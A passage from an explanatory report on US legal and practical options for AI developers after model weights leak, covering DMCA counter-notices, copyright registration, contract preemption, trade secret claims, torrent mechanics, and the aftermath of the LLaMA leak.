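If GitHub receives an uploader's counter notice on Monday 1 March, it may restore the weights from Monday 15 March, the tenth business day, and must do so by Friday 19 March. To prevent this, the developer must sue for an order restraining the uploader from infringement. A suit that alleges only a broken contract or a stolen trade secret doesn't obviously qualify, so the developer would probably have to claim copyright infringement as well, or persuade a judge to order the removal separately.

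A developer with a US work can't file the copyright claim until the Copyright Office has acted on its application to register the work. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), a news organisation had applied to register its articles but sued before the Office had acted. The Supreme Court held unanimously that applying was not enough.

Ordinary applications can take months. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Special Handling* describes a faster route for people who expect to go to court, which costs $800 on top of the normal fee. Hypebot's *2 months left before U.S. copyright fees jump dramatically* reported that the surcharge was due to rise to $1,100 in mid-November 2026. Either amount is negligible for a company that can train a large model, but the timing might matter. The Office aims to finish within five working days but doesn't guarantee it. A request approved on 2 March should get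 an answer by 9 March, which leaves three full business days before GitHub may restore the file. The Office could easily respond to an application for something as unusual as weights with questions instead of a decision.

A refusal also allows the developer to sue, as long as it sends the complaint to the head of the Copyright Office, who may join the case to argue about whether the work can be registered. A quick refusal is therefore more useful for meeting the deadline than a slow approval. But the uploader could show the refusal to the judge, and the developer can't pay to speed up a request for reconsideration.

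Foreign works are exempt from this requirement. Mistral, a French company, could presumably have sued in the United States over Miqu without registering anything.

### What the application would have to say

The copyright application must name an author. A company can name itself as the engineers' employer, but Henderson and Lemley explain that applicants must also disclose and disclaim any AI-generated parts of a work. The Copyright Office wrote this rule for the output of generative AI, and it's unclear how it would apply to model weights. A developer that disclaimed every number the training algorithm had set would have nothing left to register. It would instead have to claim something like the selection of training data and the writing of tuning examples, as embodied in the weights, and the examiner might reject that claim. A developer that had fine-tuned someone else's model would also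 have to exclude the original model.

In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an inaccurate application can still support a valid copyright registration if the applicant didn't know about the error, whether it was one of fact or law.

The developer must also send the Copyright Office either a copy of the work or material that identifies it, and the public can ask to inspect these deposits. For ordinary programs, the Office accepts extracts of source code with trade secrets blocked out. It is unclear which extract would identify a file of 65 billion numbers, and a developer that also claims the weights as a trade secret would want to settle this before making the deposit.

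There is no public report of anyone registering a copyright in model weights. A developer could easily register the code that runs its model, but that wouldn't let the developer sue over a leaked file containing only weights.

A developer that registers its copyright before a leak may recover more money in a lawsuit. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that statutory damages and legal fees are available only if the infringement began after registration, apart from a three-month grace period for newly published works. A developer that registers in the week after a counter notice can usually claim only its actual loss and the uploader's profits. An uploader who gave the file away has no profits, and the developer would struggle to show how much it lost from one more free copy.

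### The Copyright Claims Board

A developer can keep the file offline without going to federal court. The Copyright Claims Board, a small claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office, has heard disputes involving up to $30,000 since 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, an infringement claim there also stops the host from restoring the material, if the claimant notifies the host before the material is restored.

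Filing with the Board is cheaper, at $40 plus another $60 if the case goes ahead. The developer needs only to have applied for registration, so it can block the restoration before the Office has decided whether weights are registrable. But the Board can't rule on the claim until the Office registers the work.

A claim could keep weights offline for months even if the Board never hears it. The Board first checks whether the claim meets its rules and, if it doesn't, gives the claimant two chances of 30 days each to correct it. The claimant then has 90 days to deliver the papers to the uploader and prove they were delivered. The uploader has 60 days after that to opt out, which ends the case. The statute has no rule for what the host should do with the file once a claim ends without being heard.

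The U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026) notes a rise in plainly defective claims before the Copyright Claims Board, some apparently filed only to stop hosts from restoring material. One commenter proposed that a claim block restoration only after it passes the Board's check. The Office replied that this could leave infringing material online for weeks or months, and decided to keep monitoring the problem. A party that brings claims for an improper purpose or without a reasonable basis more than once in 12 months loses access to the Board for a year.

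The Copyright Claims Board can't issue injunctions or hear claims against people outside the United States. Its rulings don't count as precedent, which would suit a developer that feared losing but would keep a developer that won from citing the ruling against the next uploader.

Uploaders can also ask the Board to declare that they haven't infringed, or claim damages there for a knowingly false notice, but the developer could opt out. An uploader who wanted a binding ruling would then have to seek a declaration from a federal court at his own expense, even though he probably got the file for free.

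### Whom a research licence binds

A contract claim requires an agreement, but not a copyright registration or an author. US courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, so a researcher who applies for a model and clicks to accept its licence has almost certainly made a contract.

Someone who opens a torrent has not agreed to the developer's terms, because he never visited the developer's site and nobody showed him any terms. Including the licence as a text file in the same folder probably wouldn't change that, since he could run the model without opening the file. Henderson and Lemley add that people often re-upload models with the licence altered or missing.

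In January 2024, Meta lost a case against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites and had copied public pages from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected Meta's contract claim because Bright Data could view those pages without logging in to an account that was subject to Meta's terms. A person who gets LLaMA from strangers by torrent has even less contact with Meta than a logged-out visitor to its sites.

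Courts dislike restrictions that follow a thing from one holder to the next. A developer might have a claim against a stranger who persuaded a researcher to break her promise not to share the weights, but most people who download leaked weights do so after she has already broken it.

### How copyright law can defeat a contract claim

Even the researcher could argue that the Copyright Act bars a contract claim. State law governs contracts, and section 301 of the Act preempts (overrides) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is such an element.

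The most helpful decision for developers is the Seventh Circuit's in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled the listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold them on CD-ROM. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the data online, although the licence prohibited commercial use. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. A suit against the researcher over leaked weights would be very close to this case. In a 2017 survey cited by Henderson and Lemley, the law professor Guy Rub placed five federal appeals courts on this side.

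The Second Circuit in New York took the opposite view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. It didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, because Genius was really trying to control copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. A developer that sued in New York over a bare promise not to copy or share the weights would probably lose for the same reason.

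The Sixth Circuit takes a middle position. In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), it said that copyright law can preempt a contract claim even over material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley think this makes sense, because Congress left some material free for the public's benefit and companies shouldn't be able to restrict its use with standard terms. But the claim in *Wrench* survived, because Taco Bell had allegedly promised to pay for the idea in dispute, and copyright includes no right to payment.

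A trial judge in California, William Alsup, went further than *Genius* in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) by asking whether the claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He decided that X's would, because X was trying to control posts that its users owned and its terms would have left no room for fair use. He distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. That distinction would help a developer more if it had supplied its weights to a bank or a hospital under an individual agreement than if it had used a standard form.

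The wording of the promise matters as much as which court hears the case. A ban on sharing the file is the easiest to challenge because it closely resembles the copyright owner's right to control distribution. A ban on commercial use is somewhat safer because a court may treat it like a requirement to pay for that use. A promise of secrecy is safer still. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the Second Circuit let a trade secret claim continue because breach of a duty of confidence is not part of copyright infringement. A research licence that requires confidentiality is therefore much more useful after a leak than one that only forbids redistribution.

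A developer could also argue that weights are so far outside copyright that section 301 doesn't apply to them. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas. Henderson and Lemley call that decision inconsistent with the statute and hope that other courts ignore it.

Where the uploader lives could affect the outcome. A US uploader who sends GitHub a counter notice consents to be sued in her home federal district. A researcher in Chicago would therefore be much more exposed to a contract claim than one in New York, unless the licence required disputes to be heard elsewhere.

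### Three possible defendants

The developer's prospects depend heavily on whom it sues.

| Defendant | Best claim | Main obstacle | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original leaker | Trade secret, with breach of contract | Proving who leaked the file | Injunction, and damages that the leaker may be unable to pay |
| An anonymous re-uploader | Copyright | Uncertain copyright, and no name or address | Removal of one copy |
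| A company selling a product built on the leak | Trade secret if it got the file early, otherwise copyright | Proving that the product uses the weights | Injunction against the product, and substantial damages |

The developer can still hold the leaker liable after the weights have spread, if it can identify him. Download records might identify him, and insiders can leave more detailed evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reports that xAI, in its trade secret dispute with OpenAI, alleged that an employee had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. The federal anti-hacking law would help against an outsider who broke in. It probably wouldn't apply to a researcher who was allowed to access the weights, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't violate the law by misusing material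 they are allowed to access.

The developer has no contract claim against the re-uploader and, unless it acts within hours or days, probably no trade secret left, so it would have to rely on copyright. Copyright owners can use a subpoena to make a host identify an uploader, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that they can't use it against companies that only provide internet access, so it won't help if he shared the file by torrent. The developer would have to sue a "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand his name, so it would need a copyright registration first. If he lives abroad and has no assets in the United States, a judgment might be worth very little.

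The company can be found and can pay damages, but the developer must show that the company itself did something wrong. xAI failed to do this when it accused OpenAI of benefiting from source code and other confidential information that former xAI employees had taken with them. Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take the information. *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the amended complaint for good in June because xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

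Weights should be easier to trace than source code. Beck Reed Riden warn that without deep access to the defendant's systems, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities. But a product built on leaked weights runs those weights, perhaps slightly altered by fine-tuning. If the company behind the product publishes its model, the original developer can compare the files. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the developer could start by comparing the two models' answers, which is how people first connected Miqu with Mistral. Henderson and Lemley also cite research that recovered the exact values of some layers of a closed model through its public interface. A match in even one large layer would be strong evidence and should persuade a judge to order the company to hand over the rest of the weights.

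The company might respond that the developer had misused its copyright. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company couldn't enforce its copyright because its standard licence banned customers from developing competing products for 99 years. The defendants could use this defence even though they had never signed that licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited people from using the model to improve rival language models, a restriction Meta dropped in Llama 3.1. If a developer's licence has a similar term, someone who never agreed to it might be able to use it as a defence against the developer's copyright claim.

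After a widely reported leak, a company that didn't check where its third-party weights came from would also have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know they were leaked. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, advises checking the origin of third-party weights, especially those obtained through an intermediary.

### Why developers might have held back

No developer is known to have explained publicly why it didn't sue over a leak, so the reasons can only be inferred. Cost is unlikely to have deterred the largest companies, as Henderson and Lemley point out. A general dislike of lawsuits is also an unlikely reason. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July over plans for consumer devices, even though the two companies were still partners in bringing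 ChatGPT to Apple's products.

A developer could plausibly fear that a lawsuit would set an adverse precedent. Takedown notices usually work while the law is unsettled, but a ruling that weights have no copyright would weaken the notices for every developer. Since a victory over one uploader would bring in almost nothing, even a developer that expects to win would risk much more than it could gain.

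Suing could also damage a developer's position in other cases. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies collect huge amounts of data from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and would benefit if courts refused to enforce them. A developer that won a contract claim over its weights would help the websites that might sue it. In a copyright case, the defendant would have reason to demand records of what the developer had trained on, which authors suing the same company would want to see.

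The simplest explanation for why Meta and Mistral didn't sue over their leaks is that there was nobody worth suing. They faced hobbyists, researchers and anonymous accounts, and both companies had newer models to promote. Mistral's mild request for attribution suggests that it didn't consider the leak very harmful. Douyin did sue over a model, but its opponent was a company with a competing app.

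These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the record so far which of them apply. A better test would be if a large American competitor built a product from leaked weights. If the developer of those weights then sued for trade secret theft but not for copyright infringement, that would be good evidence that it feared how a court would rule on the copyright claim.

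## Whether removals slow the spread of leaked weights

Developers have sent takedown notices over leaked weights but have not sued, so the practical value of a claim to the weights depends largely on what removals achieve. One view is that removals achieve nothing once copies are circulating. In 2024 Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2, then withdrew it a few hours later because it had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that people had already reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concludes that it "effectively can never be removed from the internet". Microsoft had published the model deliberately, but leaked weights can spread in the same way.

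Supporters of removals accept that nobody can delete the last copy, but argue that removals still make a leak harder to find, slower to download and more awkward to use, which deters some people. Both views can be right about the same leak. A developer needs to know how many people the extra trouble deters, and whether they are the people it is worried about.

### How a torrent works without a host

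To share a file by torrent, a program divides it into pieces and calculates a hash of each piece, a short number that changes completely if anything in the piece changes. It then hashes the list of piece hashes together with the file names and sizes. The result, called the infohash, identifies the torrent. It is 160 bits long, so it can be written in 40 characters and fits in a social media post.

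Torrents originally relied on a tracker, a server that listed the people sharing each file. Shutting down the tracker made those people hard to find. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes a system that spreads the list across the users' own computers instead. Each computer, called a node, chooses a random 160-bit ID. The nodes whose IDs are closest to a torrent's infohash, the 160-bit hash that identifies it, store the addresses of the people sharing that torrent.

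To determine which number is "closest", the program compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result is the distance between them. For example, the distance between 1011 and 1001 is 0010, or 2, while the distance between 1011 and 0011 is 1000, or 8.

A new downloader's program first asks the nodes it knows whose IDs are closest to the infohash for addresses for the torrent. If a node has any, it sends them. If not, it sends the contact details of the closest nodes it knows, usually eight, and the program asks those. When the program can't find closer nodes, it leaves its own address with the nearest ones so the next downloader can find it. Downloaders also upload the pieces they already have to each other.

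Downloaders find people sharing the leaked weights by searching a network of nodes, most of which are ordinary people's computers. The nodes store the sharers' internet addresses, not the weights. A developer can ask GitHub or 4chan to delete a post that contains the link, but anyone who saved the link can still use it. No company has a central copy of the file or the list of people sharing it, so no host could end the sharing by complying with a takedown notice. The developer can run the same search to collect the sharers' addresses, but it would normally have to sue to learn their names.

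A torrent download can be completed as long as every piece is on at least one connected computer, even if nobody online has the whole file. Suppose 60 people keep complete copies, and each is online a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is online at any moment is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8%. If half of them stop sharing, the chance is still 95.8%. With five people left, it falls to 41%, so a downloader might have to wait. Frightening off half the people who share a popular torrent therefore has almost no effect on its availability, but an unpopular torrent can become unavailable without any legal action.

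### File sizes and compression

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, and at four bits each they take up about 33 gigabytes. The table shows how long each version would take to download over a home connection at a steady 100 megabits per second.

| Bits per weight | Size of 65 billion weights | Download time |
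|---|---|---|
| 16 | 130 GB | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 8 | 65 GB | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 4 | 32.5 GB | 43 minutes |

Real four-bit files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors, which the software uses to approximately recover the original numbers from the rounded ones. A simple four-bit version of the largest LLaMA model is 36.8 gigabytes, according to TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, a Hugging Face page that offers compressed copies.

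Compression somewhat reduces a model's quality. *quantize*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, reports this loss using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Simple four-bit compression raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 5.91 to 6.16, or about 4%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose 2.5%, to 5.39. The compressed 13-billion-parameter model therefore predicted text better than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, in a file about half the size. These measurements are old, and TheBloke recommends a newer four-bit method that gives better quality in a 39-gigabyte file.

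Someone passing on a leak can compress the weights to a much smaller size and still have a useful model. Compression also changes the file's hash, so a host that automatically blocked exact copies of Meta's original files would miss a compressed version, and neither the developer nor the host could find it by searching for the original hash.

### LLaMA after Meta's notices

Meta's first known notice, to Hugging Face, is dated 6 March 2023. The day before, someone had uploaded a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model to the site in the format that Hugging Face's software uses. The page's edit history, preserved in a later copy, *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023), shows that the uploader deleted the first conversion as unreliable on 8 March and replaced it with a better one. The original page was still available on 30 May, when another user duplicated it as *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf*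 (linhvu, 2023).

New copies also appeared. The account huggyllama uploaded the largest model to Hugging Face in April, about two weeks after Meta's notice to GitHub, according to the edit history of *llama-65b* (huggyllama, 2023). At one point, Hugging Face counted 193,615 downloads in a month for the same account's copy of the smallest model. It also counted 590 adapters for that copy, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Automated programs often download the same model repeatedly, so far fewer people may have used it.

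Software for running LLaMA also spread quickly. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp on 10 March, ten days before Meta's notice to GitHub. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Willison (2023) describes running the two smaller models on his laptop within a day. Other people ran the smallest one on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, on 12 March and on a phone on 13 March. Both were too slow for practical use, taking about ten seconds per token on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone. By 18 March, according to Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023), people had built "a ridiculous amount of stuff" around the model.

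The largest model needed better hardware, but shawwn, the researcher who published the llama-dl script, said it could run on a single A100, a professional graphics chip that cost around $2 an hour to rent.

Meta's notices plainly did not contain the spread of LLaMA, but Meta is known to have sent very few of them. Hugging Face took down the copy that Meta reported, while other copies that Meta could also have reported stayed on the same site under names that anyone could find with a search. LLaMA's history is therefore little evidence of whether notices would have slowed the spread if Meta had looked for new copies every day and reported each one.

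### What people lose when a hosted copy disappears

Getting LLaMA to work in early March took some patience. Willison's notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, begin with a 240-gigabyte download, after which the user had to compile llama.cpp, install a suitable version of Python, convert the weights to a new format and compress them. shawwn told The Verge that poor settings in Meta's code had led many people on Twitter to decide LLaMA was bad. Without a penalty for repetition, for example, the model kept repeating itself. He fixed the settings and published his code.

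Each of these obstacles lasted only until someone shared a solution. The solutions ended up on hosting sites, which can be sent takedown notices. TheBloke's page, for example, gives a single command that downloads a compressed LLaMA from Hugging Face and runs it. If Hugging Face removed that page, the command would fail, and a user would have to find another copy, check that it was genuine and perhaps convert it. That might take an experienced programmer an hour, and a beginner might give up.

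The llama-dl script gives a rough idea of how much time a removal can add. In an early version of the README, shawwn reported downloading all four models from Meta's own servers in 19 minutes. He told The Verge that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and he may have used different machines. But even 16 hours is a short wait for someone who badly wants the model, and the download needs little attention while it runs.

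### Weight deltas

Some researchers went to considerable trouble to avoid redistributing LLaMA. Vicuna was a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA, and its weights were LLaMA's with mostly small changes. Instead of publishing them, its makers subtracted the original weights and published the difference:

delta = Vicuna weights − LLaMA weights

Anyone who already had LLaMA could add Vicuna's delta file to it to get Vicuna. FastChat, the project that released Vicuna on 30 March 2023, said it used a delta "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Stanford's researchers, who had been withholding Alpaca's weights, published a delta two weeks later, according to the edit history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). The makers of StableVicuna, another chatbot, also published a delta.

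A delta contains one number for every weight, so it saves no space, and the user has to download two large files instead of one. According to FastChat, combining the files for the 13-billion-parameter version needed about 60 gigabytes of memory, though an option could reduce this to less than 16.

People who followed the rules bore most of this burden. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, a user called cleblainclb, who had requested access to LLaMA and received no answer, asked whether there was a "really open" alternative. Other people used the leak. *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, a guide for MiniGPT-4, which describes images with Vicuna's help, says the project can't distribute LLaMA's weights and tells users to get them through Hugging Face's instructions "or from the Internet". In *MiniGPT-4-LLaMA*, wangrongsheng offers the combined weights, so users need neither LLaMA nor the delta. The European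 Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, notes that a leaked version of LLaMA is "in wide circulation".

By releasing deltas, the researchers did avoid publishing copies of LLaMA themselves. This is good evidence that a developer's claim can influence identifiable people with reputations to protect, even when nobody has established that it is valid. But FastChat's stated reason was the licence, not the takedown notices, and the project might have done the same if Meta had never sent any.

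On 22 June 2023, FastChat stopped using deltas and released a new version of Vicuna as complete weights, without explaining the change.

There is less evidence about companies, which rarely announce which models they decide not to use. Willison warned in March 2023 that it might not be legal to build a commercial product on LLaMA. Unless Meta relaxed the licence, he expected LLaMA to end up as proof that language models could run on home computers, rather than as something people would keep building on. In *minigpt 4 vicuna 13b*, the developer nelsonjchen restricted an online demonstration to non-commercial use because it involved LLaMA, and expected a free replacement soon. These comments suggest that the legal risk mattered to people who might have built products, but they don't show how many companies it deterred.

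### Studies of film and music piracy

Economists were studying how enforcement affects piracy long before AI model weights began to leak. They usually compare people or countries that relied heavily on a pirate site with others that didn't, before and after the site became unavailable.

*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) examined film sales after the US government shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site, in January 2012. The site held 25 million gigabytes of users' files, many of them pirated films. In the month before the closure, the share of internet users who visited it or its sister site ranged from just under 2% in the United States to nearly 17% in Spain. Across the 12 countries studied, digital film sales and rentals rose more where Megaupload had been more popular. The researchers estimated that the closure raised the participating studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to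 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

Results were less encouraging in Germany, where authorities closed the streaming site kino.to. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries. The closure did little to reduce piracy or increase legal viewing, mainly because users quickly moved to other pirate sites. An earlier version of the study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, found a significant but short-lived fall in piracy. Afterwards the audience was spread over more sites, which could make the next closure less effective.

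British courts instead ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) found that blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 didn't increase the use of legal sites. Its users went to other pirate sites or to VPN services, which can get around a block. After the courts ordered 53 sites blocked in 2014, affected users pirated less, and their use of legal subscription sites rose by 7% to 12%. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of finding new sites and learning to use them.

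That study gives qualified support to the argument for friction. It followed people for only three months after each set of blocks, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2020), so the effect may have faded afterwards. The research centre behind it receives donations from the American film industry's trade association, though Danaher and colleagues state that nobody outside the team had any control over the work. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, not enforcement, have reduced piracy.

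Enforcement can also target the people who download. Danaher and Smith cite research that found music sales in France rose 20% to 25% after a law threatened repeat offenders with losing internet access. Another study they cite found that digital music sales in Sweden rose 48% after the country strengthened copyright enforcement. The equivalent after a leak would be pursuing the people who share the torrent, which no AI developer is known to have tried.

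These results are hard to apply to weights. Someone who pirates films usually wants a new one every week and has to keep finding a site that works, whereas someone who wants a leaked model needs to find it only once and can then use it for years. Megaupload's closure also removed millions of files at once, while a notice usually removes one page or repository. A notice is closer to the block on The Pirate Bay, which left plenty of alternatives and had no measurable benefit for legal sites.

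The studies also measured legal consumption, so their results depend on people having a legal alternative. A viewer who couldn't find a pirated film could rent it, but in March 2023, someone outside the research community who couldn't find LLaMA had no way to buy it from Meta. Developers that sell access to their models are in a better position, because a user who finds the leak too much trouble may pay for access instead.

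### What a developer might want from a removal

Preventing misuse is the hardest goal to achieve. In their letter to Meta, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law warned that models like LLaMA, once public, would "always be available to bad actors". Cutting the number of people who obtain a leaked file from 10,000 to 1,000 would please a film studio, but if the file is a model, it would do little for public safety if the remaining 1,000 included all the competent criminals, who have the strongest reasons to persist. Removals could still stop some impulsive or unskilled people. shawwn thought that using a language model for harm took talent, dedication and time, which he believed malicious people tended to lack, but those who have all three can also use a torrent.

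Removing leaked copies also doesn't prevent misuse by people who had permission to download the model. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

Protecting revenue is more realistic, because a developer only has to make the leak less attractive than the paid product for most of its customers. Meta had no such product to protect, since it gave LLaMA to researchers for free. For a company that charges for its best model, the most damaging copies would probably be on websites that let people use the leaked model without installing anything. Customers need to be able to find those sites, so the developer can find them too, and there are far fewer of them than people with a copy of the file.

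Notices may also help deter commercial use, mostly by drawing attention to the developer's existing claim. A company with investors and a legal department has reason to avoid weights of doubtful origin whether or not Hugging Face still hosts them. A public notice makes it harder for that company to say later that it didn't know the developer objected. Notices work best against established businesses in countries where the developer can sue. A small firm that keeps its model on its own servers may reasonably expect that nobody will find out.

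The easiest goal for a developer to achieve is showing that it defends its rights, because success doesn't depend on how many copies survive. A dated notice is evidence that the developer objected and took some action, but it has limited value if the developer then ignores obvious copies. A developer does not normally lose its copyright by staying silent, but a defendant in a trade secret case could ask why Meta reported one page on Hugging Face and left others online. Meta could easily show diligence by reporting *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF*, a new conversion of the largest model, because PhilLovesCats, who posted it, invites copyright owners to complain so that the offending material can be removed.

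When a developer can stop sending notices depends on its goal. If it mainly wants a record, a few prompt notices may be enough. If it wants to protect revenue, it has to keep monitoring for as long as the model is worth paying for. If it mainly fears misuse by skilled criminals, notices are a poor substitute for securing the weights before they leak.

### How Meta's open releases confuse the evidence

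LLaMA's history is useful for judging Meta's notices only until 18 July 2023, 120 days after the notice to GitHub. Llama 2 came out that day and gave most people a better model that they could use legally, including in commercial products. FastChat released a version of Vicuna based on Llama 2 two weeks later.

Interest in the largest leaked model eventually collapsed. The compressed copies offered by TheBloke and PhilLovesCats get only 168 and 270 downloads a month. Removals can't explain this, because both pages are still up. People had newer models that were better and often smaller, and PhilLovesCats mentions that the old files had become very hard to use with modern software.

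The continued popularity of the smallest LLaMA on Hugging Face is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that enforcement is hopeless or that Meta stopped caring. Meta now distributes Llama models on the same site to users who fill in a form, accept a licence and wait for approval, which can take a few days according to Meta's *Hugging Face* documentation. Once Meta was giving away better models there, it had little reason to spend money removing an old one.

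Even the evidence from the four months before Llama 2 is imperfect. Meta's chief AI scientist was publicly supporting open models at the time, and people may have guessed that Meta would tolerate copies or release the next version openly. FastChat may have published complete weights in June because it expected this, because Meta had privately given permission, or because so many others had already done it.
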